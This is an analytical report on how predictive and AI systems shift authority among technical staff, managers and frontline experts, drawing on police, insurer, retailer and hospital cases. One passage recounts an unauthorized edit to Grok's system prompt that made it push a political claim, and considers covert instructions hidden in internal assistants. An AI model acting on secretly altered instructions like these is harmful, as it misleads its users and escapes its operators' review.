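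By then the officers trusted their own searches more than CAS. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that let them label police reports and calculate when past crimes had probably occurred. The tool had no learning algorithm and made no predictions. They based their recommendations on it and on their own judgment, sometimes using CAS as a check. "We don't refer to CAS anymore", Wendy said. Waardenburg calls the officers curators at this stage because they were choosing what to use in place of the predictions instead of translating them.

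The managers did not know about the change. The head of the intelligence department thought they needed only a clear recommendation, and he told his staff to "keep these choices away from police management". The managers checked their phones during presentations and then usually did what the officers advised. Eventually the officers showed a single slide with no source. One such slide recommended alcohol and drug tests for drivers on weekend nights at particular locations.

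In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the intelligence officers had real authority. The managers could have rejected any recommendation, but they had stopped looking at the reasons for it. The intelligence officers also benefited from the algorithm's reputation. One manager said he expected their advice to be valuable because people who understood CAS had thought about it. Waardenburg and colleagues found that police officers increasingly believed algorithmic decisions were objective, even as they came to depend on the intelligence officers' judgment.

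This was one department of about 15 people, and other stations may have used CAS differently. But Waardenburg also attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers. By the end of her fieldwork, the officers at these meetings collectively stressed the need to replace the predictions, so the practice, or at least the wish for it, had probably spread beyond the station she studied.

### Why nobody explained the map

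Waardenburg blames the officers' difficulties on the opacity of machine learning, which she says made the boundary between them and the model impassable. That seems too strong for this system, which she calls relatively basic. In a logistic regression, each variable adds its own amount to z. A data scientist could have explained a red square by comparing those amounts with the ones for an average square and listing the largest differences.

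Suppose, with invented numbers, that recent burglaries raise z by 1.2 and house prices raise it by 0.1. The burglaries multiply the odds of another one by e^1.2, or about 3.3, while the house prices multiply them by only 1.1. Fred would have known to suggest patrols. When variables overlap, as counts of crime over different periods do, the way their contribution is divided between them is partly arbitrary, and a large contribution doesn't prove that the variable caused anything. Still, Wendy could probably have had the top three reasons she wanted.

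If so, how the police were organized mattered at least as much as the mathematics. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. They believed the model's reasoning probably went beyond human reasoning, and they thought they could produce good predictions without being close to police work. They knew the model much better than the intelligence officers did, but the officers could talk to the managers. The data scientists lost most of their influence over how this station used the model, and they didn't notice.

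Go-betweens also shape predictions in Germany and Switzerland. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a three-year study of predictive policing there, describes an officer at a Swiss station in 2016 who loaded the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, a program that marks areas with an increased risk of another burglary within 72 hours. He checked each alert against the underlying data and dismissed one because the incident looked like relationship trouble rather than professional burglary. For the others he wrote memos, each with a map and recommended measures, which central planning passed on to local stations.

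Egbert and Leese call this a chain of translation. Police turn crimes into data, software turns the data into risk estimates, analysts turn the estimates into maps and memos, and patrols act on them. The patrols then affect which crimes enter the data next. Someone can drop or reshape a prediction at any handover. The Swiss officer seems to have done so routinely as part of his job, whereas the Dutch officers hid their substitutions from managers. In both places, the people who received the advice saw only what an intermediary chose to send them.

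### What became of the system

After an evaluation, the Dutch police decided to phase out CAS from December 1, 2025. By then it was a simpler model, based on recent crimes in and around each square and the number of known suspects living nearby, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. The entry also describes the go-between's role as official procedure. Staff at a police team's information hub combined the output with other information and wrote a recommendation for deployment.

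The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly dropped CAS, and a member of parliament asked the justice minister why. The minister replied that CAS had helped several police teams but conceded that its exact operational value was unclear (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi*, 2026). The police's criteria for it no longer met current norms, and fixing the shortcomings would have taken more effort than the benefits justified. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) wrote more bluntly, in *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte*, that the algorithm "predicted" crime for years without proof that it worked.

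A ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, had already acknowledged that the national Court of Audit found too little ongoing checking of the model for bias. The police stopped using neighborhood population data after 2022.

The intelligence officers at Waardenburg's station sometimes attached suspects to a prediction when they gave advice, which an evaluation of the model alone would have missed. The minister also said that the output of CAS concerned areas and never people, which is true of the map but not of this advice.

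The withdrawal fits Aghion and Tirole's point that a superior can take authority back once she is well informed. But it took the police ten years, and they withdrew only the model. The intelligence officers at Waardenburg's station had largely stopped depending on the model by 2019, so they may have lost very little.

### Data professionals who disown their decisions

The Dutch police's data professionals have considerable discretion, but many don't see themselves as powerful. Most of the 21 people Fest and colleagues interviewed had held their jobs for less than two years, and they often worked far from daily police operations. They cared about privacy and fairness, and several saw the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm falsely flagged parents for fraud, as a warning.

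Fest and colleagues asked them how they decide when a system is good enough for a pilot or regular use. Many had tested accuracy, but 12 admitted that in most cases no benchmark or target value existed. One had built a dashboard that turned green when a model was accurate enough. When asked who had set that threshold, he said that such standards are things "data scientists just kinda make up". Nearly all knew of the force's quality framework for big data, but they did not use such tools regularly. None recalled checking their reading of the rules with a privacy officer or lawyer before building it into a system.

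The interviewees distanced themselves from responsibility in several ways. About half said their work did not directly affect citizens, and 85% pointed to the managers, peers or users who would also make decisions or catch mistakes. Twelve said they were not responsible for errors in a system as long as everyone knew it was experimental. Some put off questions of value until the system was closer to completion. One said that nobody gets shot because he puts something at the top of a list, but conceded that the ranking determines what officers see and therefore what they pursue.

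The findings rest on what people said in interviews, and a new profession may simply lack settled rules. They still pose a problem for a strong version of the view that technical staff gain most. Most of those asked said they judged their work mainly by whether its users were satisfied, which gives users some say over the result. But a satisfied user can't speak for a citizen whom the system wrongly marks as high risk. If data professionals also leave the risk of such errors to someone else, a setting can take effect without anyone having weighed its consequences.

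### Data scientists and prompt editors in companies

Technical staff in companies have sometimes gained authority through open conflict. Waardenburg and colleagues describe one such conflict at a telecommunications firm, drawing on an early version of a study of it. Data scientists there said they could predict customers' behavior from data alone. The account managers, who made their living from personal relationships with those customers, saw this as a threat to their purpose and refused to engage with the analytics. The dispute eventually led to layoffs among the account managers.

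The published version, *Make Way for the Algorithms* by Pachidi, Berends, Faraj and Huysman (2021), adds that the account managers pretended to comply while trying to carry on as before, which unintentionally helped bring about the change they opposed. The firm changed its view of what was worth knowing about a customer, and therefore of whose judgment counted. But the data scientists couldn't lay anyone off. They gained authority because the firm's leaders accepted their claim, so the case is also evidence for the authority of managers.

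Language models can give technical staff more direct influence, because a few lines in a system prompt affect every answer. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not name the person who made it.

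Whoever made the edit had no formal authority to decide what Grok would say about South Africa, but their access let them do so for some hours. xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

The authority of Grok's editor was short-lived because the answers were strange and millions of people could see them. An edit to an internal assistant might attract much less attention. If an administrator told a hospital's note-writing tool to leave out minor complaints, or a company's sales assistant to favor one product, users would see plausible text and have little reason to suspect a new instruction. The Dutch intelligence officers kept their influence longer than Grok's editor did partly because their advice looked like what managers expected.

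### Orders, budgets and settings

Technical staff work under other people's orders and budgets. National police managers commissioned CAS, chose to build it in-house and hired the data scientists. The police leadership could end it, whatever its developers thought. An employee whose project can end at the next budget round has weak authority, so the objection is persuasive about who decides whether a system exists and what it is broadly for.

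It is less persuasive on how the system behaves, because orders rarely specify the settings. An order to deploy patrols more efficiently doesn't determine how dark a square should be on the map or what time to assign to a burglary that happened while the owner was at work. At least nine of the interviews by Fest and colleagues mentioned projects without clear requirements, goals or deadlines. One data professional explained that the people who commission a project often can't say what they want in technical terms. He and his colleagues then propose an interpretation and ask for approval, and "generally they say yes, because they don't have a better idea themselves".

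Technical staff therefore supply much of the content of management's orders, but they may not be formally accountable for it. In a survey of American hospitals, for instance, IT staff were the group least often accountable for evaluating AI.

Managers and frontline experts can narrow the gap if technical staff explain the choice in terms they understand, as the Toronto hospital's data team does with its table of alerts and misses. That requires patience on both sides, which the Dutch police did not always have. One manager cut off an intelligence officer's explanation with "You lost me at http." Even in Toronto, the data team prepares the table the clinicians choose from.

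## The case that managers gain most

Managers choose which AI systems the organization buys and what those systems are meant to achieve, though they rarely set a threshold or write a system prompt. They can also tie a system's output to budgets, targets and performance reviews, and the case that they gain most rests largely on this power. An expert's judgment is hard to direct because a supervisor usually sees only the result and can't tell whether another decision would have been better. When a system predicts what the result should be, the supervisor can question or penalize any difference between the prediction and the actual result without examining the case or understanding the model.

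In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the committee mastered the facts behind one proposal in five, and the analyst's choice prevailed 72% of the time. If a new system helped the committee master three in five, that figure would fall to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, although nobody's formal rights had changed. This calculation assumes that the system does inform the committee. A manager who wrongly believes she is informed may overrule her staff just as often as an informed one, with worse results.

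### From forecast to target at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group owns the largest health insurer in the United States and sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth reviews the care members receive after a hospital stay, including care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients get daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in 2020, so the vendor and its customer now have the same owner. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, write that Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health have also bought similar prediction capabilities.

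naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry. The tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much she will recover there and what help she will need afterwards. These forecasts have an obvious use, since someone has to order safety equipment and arrange care at home before she leaves.

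STAT's *Denied by AI* found that managers also held employees to the forecast. It reports that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who didn't stay close to the projections could lose their jobs. Potter says naviHealth's internal documents give this as the target for 2023. The consumer group Public Citizen says the target applied whether or not Medicare's coverage rules justified more days.

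The one percent target leaves little room for slow recoveries. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients with forecasts of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in all. If her manager applies the target to her caseload, her patients can exceed their forecasts by a total of ten days. One patient who recovers slowly could use up all ten.

A target also changes how people read the forecast. The forecast reflects what happened to similar patients, and many individuals will differ from it, some because of facts the model didn't have. Without a target, a clinician can treat a large gap between the forecast and the actual stay as a sign that the forecast was wrong about this patient, but a target makes that gap count against the clinician. If staff respond by discharging patients on the projected day, the tool will also appear more accurate than it is.

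UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fuller reply in court. About 2,000 nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals handle the cases as care coordinators. They can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict.

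Both accounts could be true. The company's reply concerns who denies coverage, while the reported target applied to employees who influence which cases reach that person. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, but that they have the final say over the schedule. At each review, they either approve more days or refer the case to a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the forecast has a reason to schedule a review near the projected discharge date and to refer a patient she might otherwise have approved. The physician may then judge the case independently, but the forecast has affected which cases he sees and when.

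A physician's signature also doesn't prove that the physician exercised much judgment. Potter notes that plaintiffs in a separate case accuse Cigna of using a system that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. Cigna is contesting that suit. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action similar to the one against UnitedHealth.

### What the lawsuit has established so far

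Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Many people know the suit for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. But the reversals make it likely that some patients who never appealed also lost care they were entitled to.

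In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court may therefore have to determine who made the decisions in practice, which is close to determining who had real authority.

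The next major ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), concerned what evidence the plaintiffs could see. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code or the underlying data. She also required evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors going back to 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans used the tool.

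Those records could matter more than the code for judging what managers did. A manager can require staff to use an AI system by changing what earns them a good review or a warning, without altering the system's settings. For example, a 1% target would not be in the source code but might appear in the coordinators' performance reviews.

Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over the board's documents on nH Predict. The company had argued that this information was irrelevant to a contract dispute. A central board gives senior managers a say over AI tools throughout a company, but it also leaves evidence of what those managers knew and when.

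The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and procedures at the same time.

Elkins left open whether nH Predict determined coverage. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defense based on the filed rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't second-guess rates that a company has filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins agreed on September 1. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth again denied liability and noted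 that the court had not certified a class action. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to seek certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Both dates may move, because she has since asked the parties to propose extensions.

For now, the evidence for the 1% target is STAT's reporting, which draws on employees and internal documents. If it is right, the case strongly supports the view that managers gain most, because they could measure and punish each departure from the forecast even though the coordinators kept their licenses, caseloads and right to approve care.

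### Resistance in a police department and a court

Other professionals have feared that managers would use AI in this way. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, draw on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. People in both places justified predictive algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgment, but police and legal professionals resented the tools because they feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers. Both groups had these fears even though judges and prosecutors usually have much more independence from managers than patrol officers do.

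The fears of deskilling and surveillance are connected. Deskilling means a job comes to require less expertise, as when an officer who once decided where to patrol is given a map to follow. That officer is easier to replace and has less standing to object. Managers need records of where officers went to check whether they followed the map, so a system bought to predict crime can also produce data about the police.

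Brayne saw this tension during five years studying the Los Angeles Police Department, which she chose because it was among the most technologically sophisticated forces, according to the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2020). Her research included interviews, ride-alongs and observation. She reports in *Big Data Surveillance* that risk scores supplemented officers' own assessments of risk and put numbers on them. Her later book describes officers' attempts to resist surveillance by police management, as the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) notes.

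Brayne and Christin found two main forms of resistance, foot-dragging and data obfuscation. Foot-dragging means using a tool as little or as slowly as possible without openly refusing. An officer might drive through a marked area once and leave, or a judge might receive a risk score and never consider it. Data obfuscation means withholding or blurring the information the tool or a supervisor needs. An officer might log a shift so vaguely that nobody can tell where he spent it.

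Both tactics limit what managers gain. Obfuscation is especially effective because much of the data managers use to monitor staff comes from the staff themselves. But people tend to resist quietly when they don't think they can refuse, so the tactics also suggest that staff took managers' power seriously. The account managers at the telecommunications firm also pretended to comply, and some still lost their jobs.

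Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of the organization rather than replacing it. This only partly supports the case for managers, because the discretion officers lose may pass to technical staff, much as it did at the Dutch student-grant office. According to the review of Brayne's book, she describes the whole chain of technology use in Los Angeles as "mired in discretionary choices".

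### Rolling up the leaf node

Managers at an online clothing retailer gained a way to measure expert judgment with much less conflict. Valentine and Hinds (2021) studied the retailer, which they call AlgoCo, in *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis*. Valentine began ten months of fieldwork there in 2017, working as an unpaid program manager, and returned a year after it ended. AlgoCo had almost 2,000 employees, about 100 of them in a central algorithms department whose head reported directly to the chief executive. One of its main measures was the keep rate, the share of an item's shipments that customers kept.

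More than 200 buyers and planners chose the stock. Executives set the total number of items and the performance targets, then divided both among directors, who divided them again. In the study's simplified example, managers of the plus-size department assign 30,000 of their 100,000 items to wovens, 20,000 each to knits, denim and bottoms, and 10,000 to dresses. Each buyer then chose styles within her share, relying partly on a feel for trends, and a planner used spreadsheets to check whether the choices would meet her targets.

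The data scientists saw AlgoCo's organization chart as a decision tree, a diagram that splits a large decision into smaller ones. The individual buyers were the tree's end points, or leaf nodes, because their managers set budgets and added up results but bought nothing themselves. The data scientists therefore built a tool that searched for the best mix of styles within one buyer's allocation.

This exposed a weakness in the chart. Managers had divided the department to keep each job manageable, and nobody had measured how the division affected results. The tool could search only within each buyer's share, so the stock it recommended depended on how the department was divided. "Rolling up the leaf node" meant pooling a whole team's allocations and running the tool on the total.

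In an invented example, the knits buyer and the denim buyer have 20,000 items each. Customers will keep 80% of the first 10,000 knits but only 65% of any beyond that, because few knits are really popular. They will keep 80% of the first 30,000 denim items.

| | Knits bought | Denim bought | Items kept | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer's share optimized separately | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,500 | 76% |
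| Shares pooled | 10,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 | 80% |

Let f₁(n₁) be the number of items customers keep from n₁ knits, and f₂(n₂) the number from n₂ denim items. Without pooling, managers fix n₁ and n₂ in advance, and the tool can improve only the choice of styles within each category. With pooling, the tool also searches for the n₁ and n₂ that maximize f₁(n₁) + f₂(n₂), subject to n₁ + n₂ = 40,000. The predicted total can't fall, because the managers' original split remains an option. Actual sales may still fall if the predictions are wrong.

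In this example, the knits buyer loses half her allocation. Previously a manager would have made that decision, but now the tool proposes it and the buyers review the combined plan as a group. The plus-size director agreed to try this arrangement. By the end of the study, AlgoCo had widely adopted the tool, but parts of the broader reorganization were still only planned.

The tool also turned buyers' intuition into data. Buyers found some of its early suggestions comical, such as putting 10,000 items into a single style. The data scientists responded by letting each buyer enter her own rules, for instance that bootcut jeans must make up 70% of the stock or that one vendor must supply 30%. These rules gave buyers a good deal of control over the result, but the company could now record each one and measure over time whether it helped. Managers had previously known whether a buyer met her targets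 but little about how she did it.

Valentine and Hinds saw little of the resistance over professional identity or autonomy that other researchers have described. The buyers' records made closer supervision possible, but buyers also got a tool that let them compare several plans at once. The planners had more to lose, because the tool automated much of the calculation they had done by hand.

### What managers can lose

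AlgoCo is also evidence against the case for managers, because the tool made their decisions measurable. Dividing a budget among staff is a large part of a buying manager's job. Once the tool could compare different ways of dividing it, data scientists could test the managers' judgment in the same way as the buyers'. The managers seem to have accepted this. One executive told a planning meeting that she understood the existing structure's drawbacks and that the company was working out a better one.

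The data scientists also got their way on a point they had earlier lost. About a year before the fieldwork, they had proposed dividing the women's department by customers' age, which predicted the keep rate better than any other customer attribute. Merchandising executives, relying mainly on intuition, chose to divide it by price instead. The data scientists later built age groups into the tool's calculations "behind the scenes," where buyers couldn't see them. Buying directors kept formal control because they could choose a different grouping. But the data scientists could now make age influence what the company bought without persuading executives to reorganize the department.

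Managers may also depend on advice or figures they can't check, as the Dutch police managers did when they relied on their intelligence officers. A strict target can make this worse. If naviHealth's staff did match nearly every stay to the forecast, executives could have seen from a report that employees were complying, but not whether patients were leaving too early. Such close compliance would also have made it harder for the company to learn where the forecasts were wrong.

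Middle managers probably bear more of these losses than executives do. A middle manager divides work, checks it and passes information upward. AlgoCo's tool could do some of the dividing, and a forecast like nH Predict's reduces some of the checking to routine. Executives still decide which systems to buy, what to reward and whether an experiment like AlgoCo's goes ahead. The evidence for this distinction is limited. AlgoCo was a young company with an unusually powerful algorithms department, and older firms may leave middle managers with much more of their coordinating work.

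Executives can direct only what the system captures, and experts often know what it omits. In its first test, AlgoCo's tool recommended buying certain men's trousers only in certain leg lengths. The buyer explained that she bought each style in every length, partly because of how she had to negotiate with vendors. The data scientists had suspected a real pattern in customers' preferences, but they changed the tool to fit her practice.

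## The case that frontline experts keep or gain power

One argument for frontline power is that an AI system works badly without knowledge of local practice, so the people who have that knowledge can bargain over how the organization designs and uses the system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they are informed subordinates. Much of what they know never reaches a database. AlgoCo's trouser buyer, for example, got her way because she knew something that the sales data didn't show.

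A newer argument concerns general-purpose tools such as chatbots. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI Is shifting power left*, Tasq AI chief executive Yoav Ziv argues that specialist departments such as legal and IT have influence because their skills are scarce. A product manager who needs a contract has to wait for the lawyers and accept their standards. If AI lets her produce a decent draft herself, she can ask whether it is good enough to use, and the lawyers' role shifts toward setting general rules and managing risk. Ziv offers no data, and his company sells AI services to businesses.

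Hospitals supply the best evidence on local knowledge, while the evidence on chatbots comes mostly from surveys of office workers.

### How nurses came to carry Duke's sepsis alerts

Frontline clinicians, not a vendor, proposed Sepsis Watch, an alert system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. An earlier warning system at the hospital had failed. It showed pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and clinicians canceled 86% of the notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). The clinicians on the new project therefore wanted a person to screen the alerts. They chose the rapid response nurses, who go to any patient in the hospital who is getting worse.

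From November 2018, one of these nurses on each shift monitored the emergency department's patients through an app on a tablet. Every hour, a deep-learning model updated its estimate of each patient's risk of sepsis. When a patient scored high or already met the criteria for sepsis, the nurse read the patient's record and phoned the attending physician, who was responsible for the patient's care but did not see the app. If the physician agreed that the patient needed sepsis treatment, the nurse checked over the following hours that staff completed each recommended step.

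*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that clinicians had a large say in configuring. They chose the criteria for sepsis, specified the data the model would use, and read patients' charts over several rounds before settling on a threshold of 60%. About one in five patients above it had sepsis. The team considered up to four high-risk alerts an hour a suitable load for one nurse. After the launch, staff feedback led the developers to lengthen the comment field and add a flag for treatments a physician had ordered. The nurses also began calling a patient's bedside nurse directly instead of going through a charge nurse.

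Nurses could propose changes, but a committee of nursing, physician and administrative leaders had to approve each one. The nurses also gained little authority over patients. A directive barred them from diagnosing or treating sepsis on their own, and at first they had to call about every patient the app flagged. They could not move a patient off the app's first list until a physician had made a decision.

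Involving clinicians this closely also takes a lot of staff time. Duke estimated that its staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not counting the students and clinical fellows who helped. Most hospitals that buy a finished product will probably give their nurses much less say.

### What the phone calls required

The nurses and the emergency physicians had rarely dealt with each other before. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). One nurse said that when nurses called, physicians at first asked who they were, and worried about being sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. Some also wanted to know why a score was high, but the nurses couldn't tell them because the model's output doesn't include reasons.

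The nurses worked out their own methods. They grouped patients from one part of the department into a single call, avoided calling during shift changes, and asked whether it was a good moment to talk. Some mentioned a detail from the record to show that they had read it.

In *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report on the same project, Elish and Watkins call this repair work. A new system disrupts working relationships, and someone has to mend them before the system can function. At Duke the nurses did most of the mending, including the emotional labor of giving a physician a risk score without seeming to question the physician's judgment. Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued. The weekly reports to Duke's committee, for example, included counts of flagged patients and completed treatments but not the effort behind the calls.

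The role did give the nurses some influence. They took pride in the work and enjoyed the investigative part, which one of them preferred to turning and cleaning patients. One physician reported becoming more alert to sepsis while imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down. Nurses also decided when to call, and some waited for more information to appear in the record. Nobody had formally given them that discretion, and Sandhu and colleagues treat the waiting as a delay that better training or design should address.

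But the nurses had little influence over treatment decisions. One said she didn't argue with a physician who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and she had only seen a screen. Another thought that urging a physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". On this evidence, Sepsis Watch gave the nurses new duties and some power over physicians' attention, but not much authority. Even this may overstate what they gained, since some of the researchers had built the system and four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop it.

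A different rule could have given them more authority. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a 2024 study, reports that nurses in another emergency department received the alerts, decided whether a physician needed to know, and passed on about 55%. By routing the alerts this way, the hospital gave those nurses authority over which ones reached a physician.

### How medical assistants at River avoided a heavier load

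Medical assistants usually lack the years of experience and the backing of senior leaders that Duke's rapid response nurses had. They weigh patients, take blood pressure and bring people to the exam room, often after one year of training. In *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification*, Kellogg (2021) followed 14 medical assistants in the primary care department of an American medical center she calls River. She observed the department for three months before a change in its software use and for 18 months afterwards, shadowing staff in more than 400 sessions.

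The software applied fixed rules to patients' records and flagged anyone due for a vaccine, a diabetes test or a Pap smear. The question of who does the extra work is the same as for an AI system, although this software did not learn from data. The doctors liked the feature and asked the assistants to operate it. Each assistant now had to look up the next day's patients, mark on the schedule which vaccines they needed, and go through the list with each doctor in the morning. One assistant said that "nothing went away" from their existing work and that the new tasks were "just added".

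Kellogg identifies three obstacles to a fairer arrangement, one of which is participation. Assistants attended the team meetings but kept quiet because they feared being seen as troublemakers. Managers learned how bad things were only when two of the best assistants began looking for other jobs. The managers then let the assistants meet alone for the first half of each staff meeting and present their complaints as a group, so that no individual would be blamed.

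The assistants' main complaint was that managers kept sending them to cover the department's blood laboratory during the hours they needed for the new work. Managers could stop doing this if doctors sent patients to the hospital's laboratory downstairs whenever the department's own was short of staff. The plan would work only if enough doctors joined in (a threshold problem), but each doctor would do best if the others sent their patients downstairs and accepted the delays (a free-rider problem).

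An invented example shows how the two problems differ. Suppose there are ten doctors, and sending patients downstairs takes 10 minutes of a doctor's day. If at least seven do it, the assistants have time to prepare, which saves every doctor 15 minutes.

| Other doctors who cooperate | Minutes gained by cooperating | Minutes gained by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 5 | 15 |

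A doctor who cooperates alone loses 10 minutes, so nobody wants to go first. Once seven others have joined, the next doctor gains more by refusing. A doctor benefits from cooperating only when exactly six others do. Yet all ten would be better off if everyone cooperated than if nobody did.

River's managers handled the threshold problem by asking the doctors who led each team to try the plan as a reversible pilot. When it turned out that patients had to come upstairs first for a printed label, managers had IT staff change the record system. To deal with free riders, managers tracked electronically which doctors were sending patients downstairs and told the team leaders, who raised it with their colleagues. One leader said that telling the team's doctors they were doing worse than other teams "helped light a fire".

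The process then repeated with new problems. Assistants reported that the rule for the pneumonia vaccine was so unreliable that they had to check each flagged patient's record. Managers and lead doctors debated whether to favor sensitivity or specificity, then rewrote the rule. They also raised the age for the shingles flag from 50 to 60. Later, one doctor asked for so much extra research that his assistant spent more than an hour a day on it. The doctor stopped asking for it after the team leader had the assistants log their time for each doctor and showed the results at a meeting.

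By the end, the assistants had protected time, a fixed list of tasks and performance reviews based on that list. They had supplied much of the information behind the changes, but doctors still decided the medical rules. Kellogg attributes the outcome to a coalition between the assistants and the managers, who wanted to keep good staff and standardize the work. Managers also gained a closer view of what doctors did, so the case also supports the argument that managers gain authority. The outcome also depended on the assistants' ability to leave, because a department that could replace them easily might have let the best ones go.

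### What physician representatives decided in Brussels

Clinicians have also helped to configure language models. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant within the Epic record that answers questions about a patient. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe the project at their own hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used the assistant between May and October 2025.

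The hospital has a network of physicians from several specialties, called EHR champions, who represent users of the electronic health record. They took part in the AI project from choosing its uses to testing the interface. In workshops, physicians asked above all for easier access to information, so the developers built a chatbot that retrieves and summarizes documents. Physicians also suggested which medical literature it should search. The champions still try each new model in clinical work for a set period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback.

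Other choices were already closed or belonged to someone else:

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Record system | The hospital, which has used Epic since 2020 |
| Running the model on the hospital's own servers | The hospital, as part of its AI strategy |
| Which patient data a user can reach | The hospital's existing access rules in Epic |
| Which documents the model reads first | The developers, who set a limit of 20 internal documents and 50,000 characters |
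| Permission to go live | The medical leadership |

The limit on documents affects what a physician learns about a patient with a long history. Physicians in the pilot noticed some gaps in what the assistant could find. For example, they complained that it missed pathology results, which the system had not indexed correctly. They could report the fault but needed the developers to fix it.

The champions are all physicians, although nurses and students also use the assistant. Ordinary users have mostly stopped giving feedback. They rated 5.8% of the assistant's answers during the pilot but fewer than 1% in routine use. The champions can veto new models, which gives them more power than Duke's nurses had, but they are a small group and may not notice problems that affect other users.

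### Employees who use AI without permission

Office workers can bypass such committees by opening a chatbot in a browser. Researchers and vendors use the term "shadow AI" for the use of AI tools without an employer's approval. Several surveys have tried to measure it, mostly funded by technology vendors. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents a survey for PagerDuty, which makes software for IT operations. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) covers one from the security company BlackFog, and *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (Help Net Security) covers one from the computer maker Lenovo.

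| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Used AI at work although they believed company policy forbade it | 66% |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 employees in the US and UK | Used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organizations with at least 1,000 workers | Used AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% |

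The survey sponsors sell products that promise to control or support workplace AI, so they benefit from alarming results. The survey questions also differ. An employee who uses an unapproved tool may not be breaking a rule, because the employer may not have one. PagerDuty's question comes closest to measuring deliberate rule-breaking, but its article describes the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI, so the share of all office professionals may be lower.

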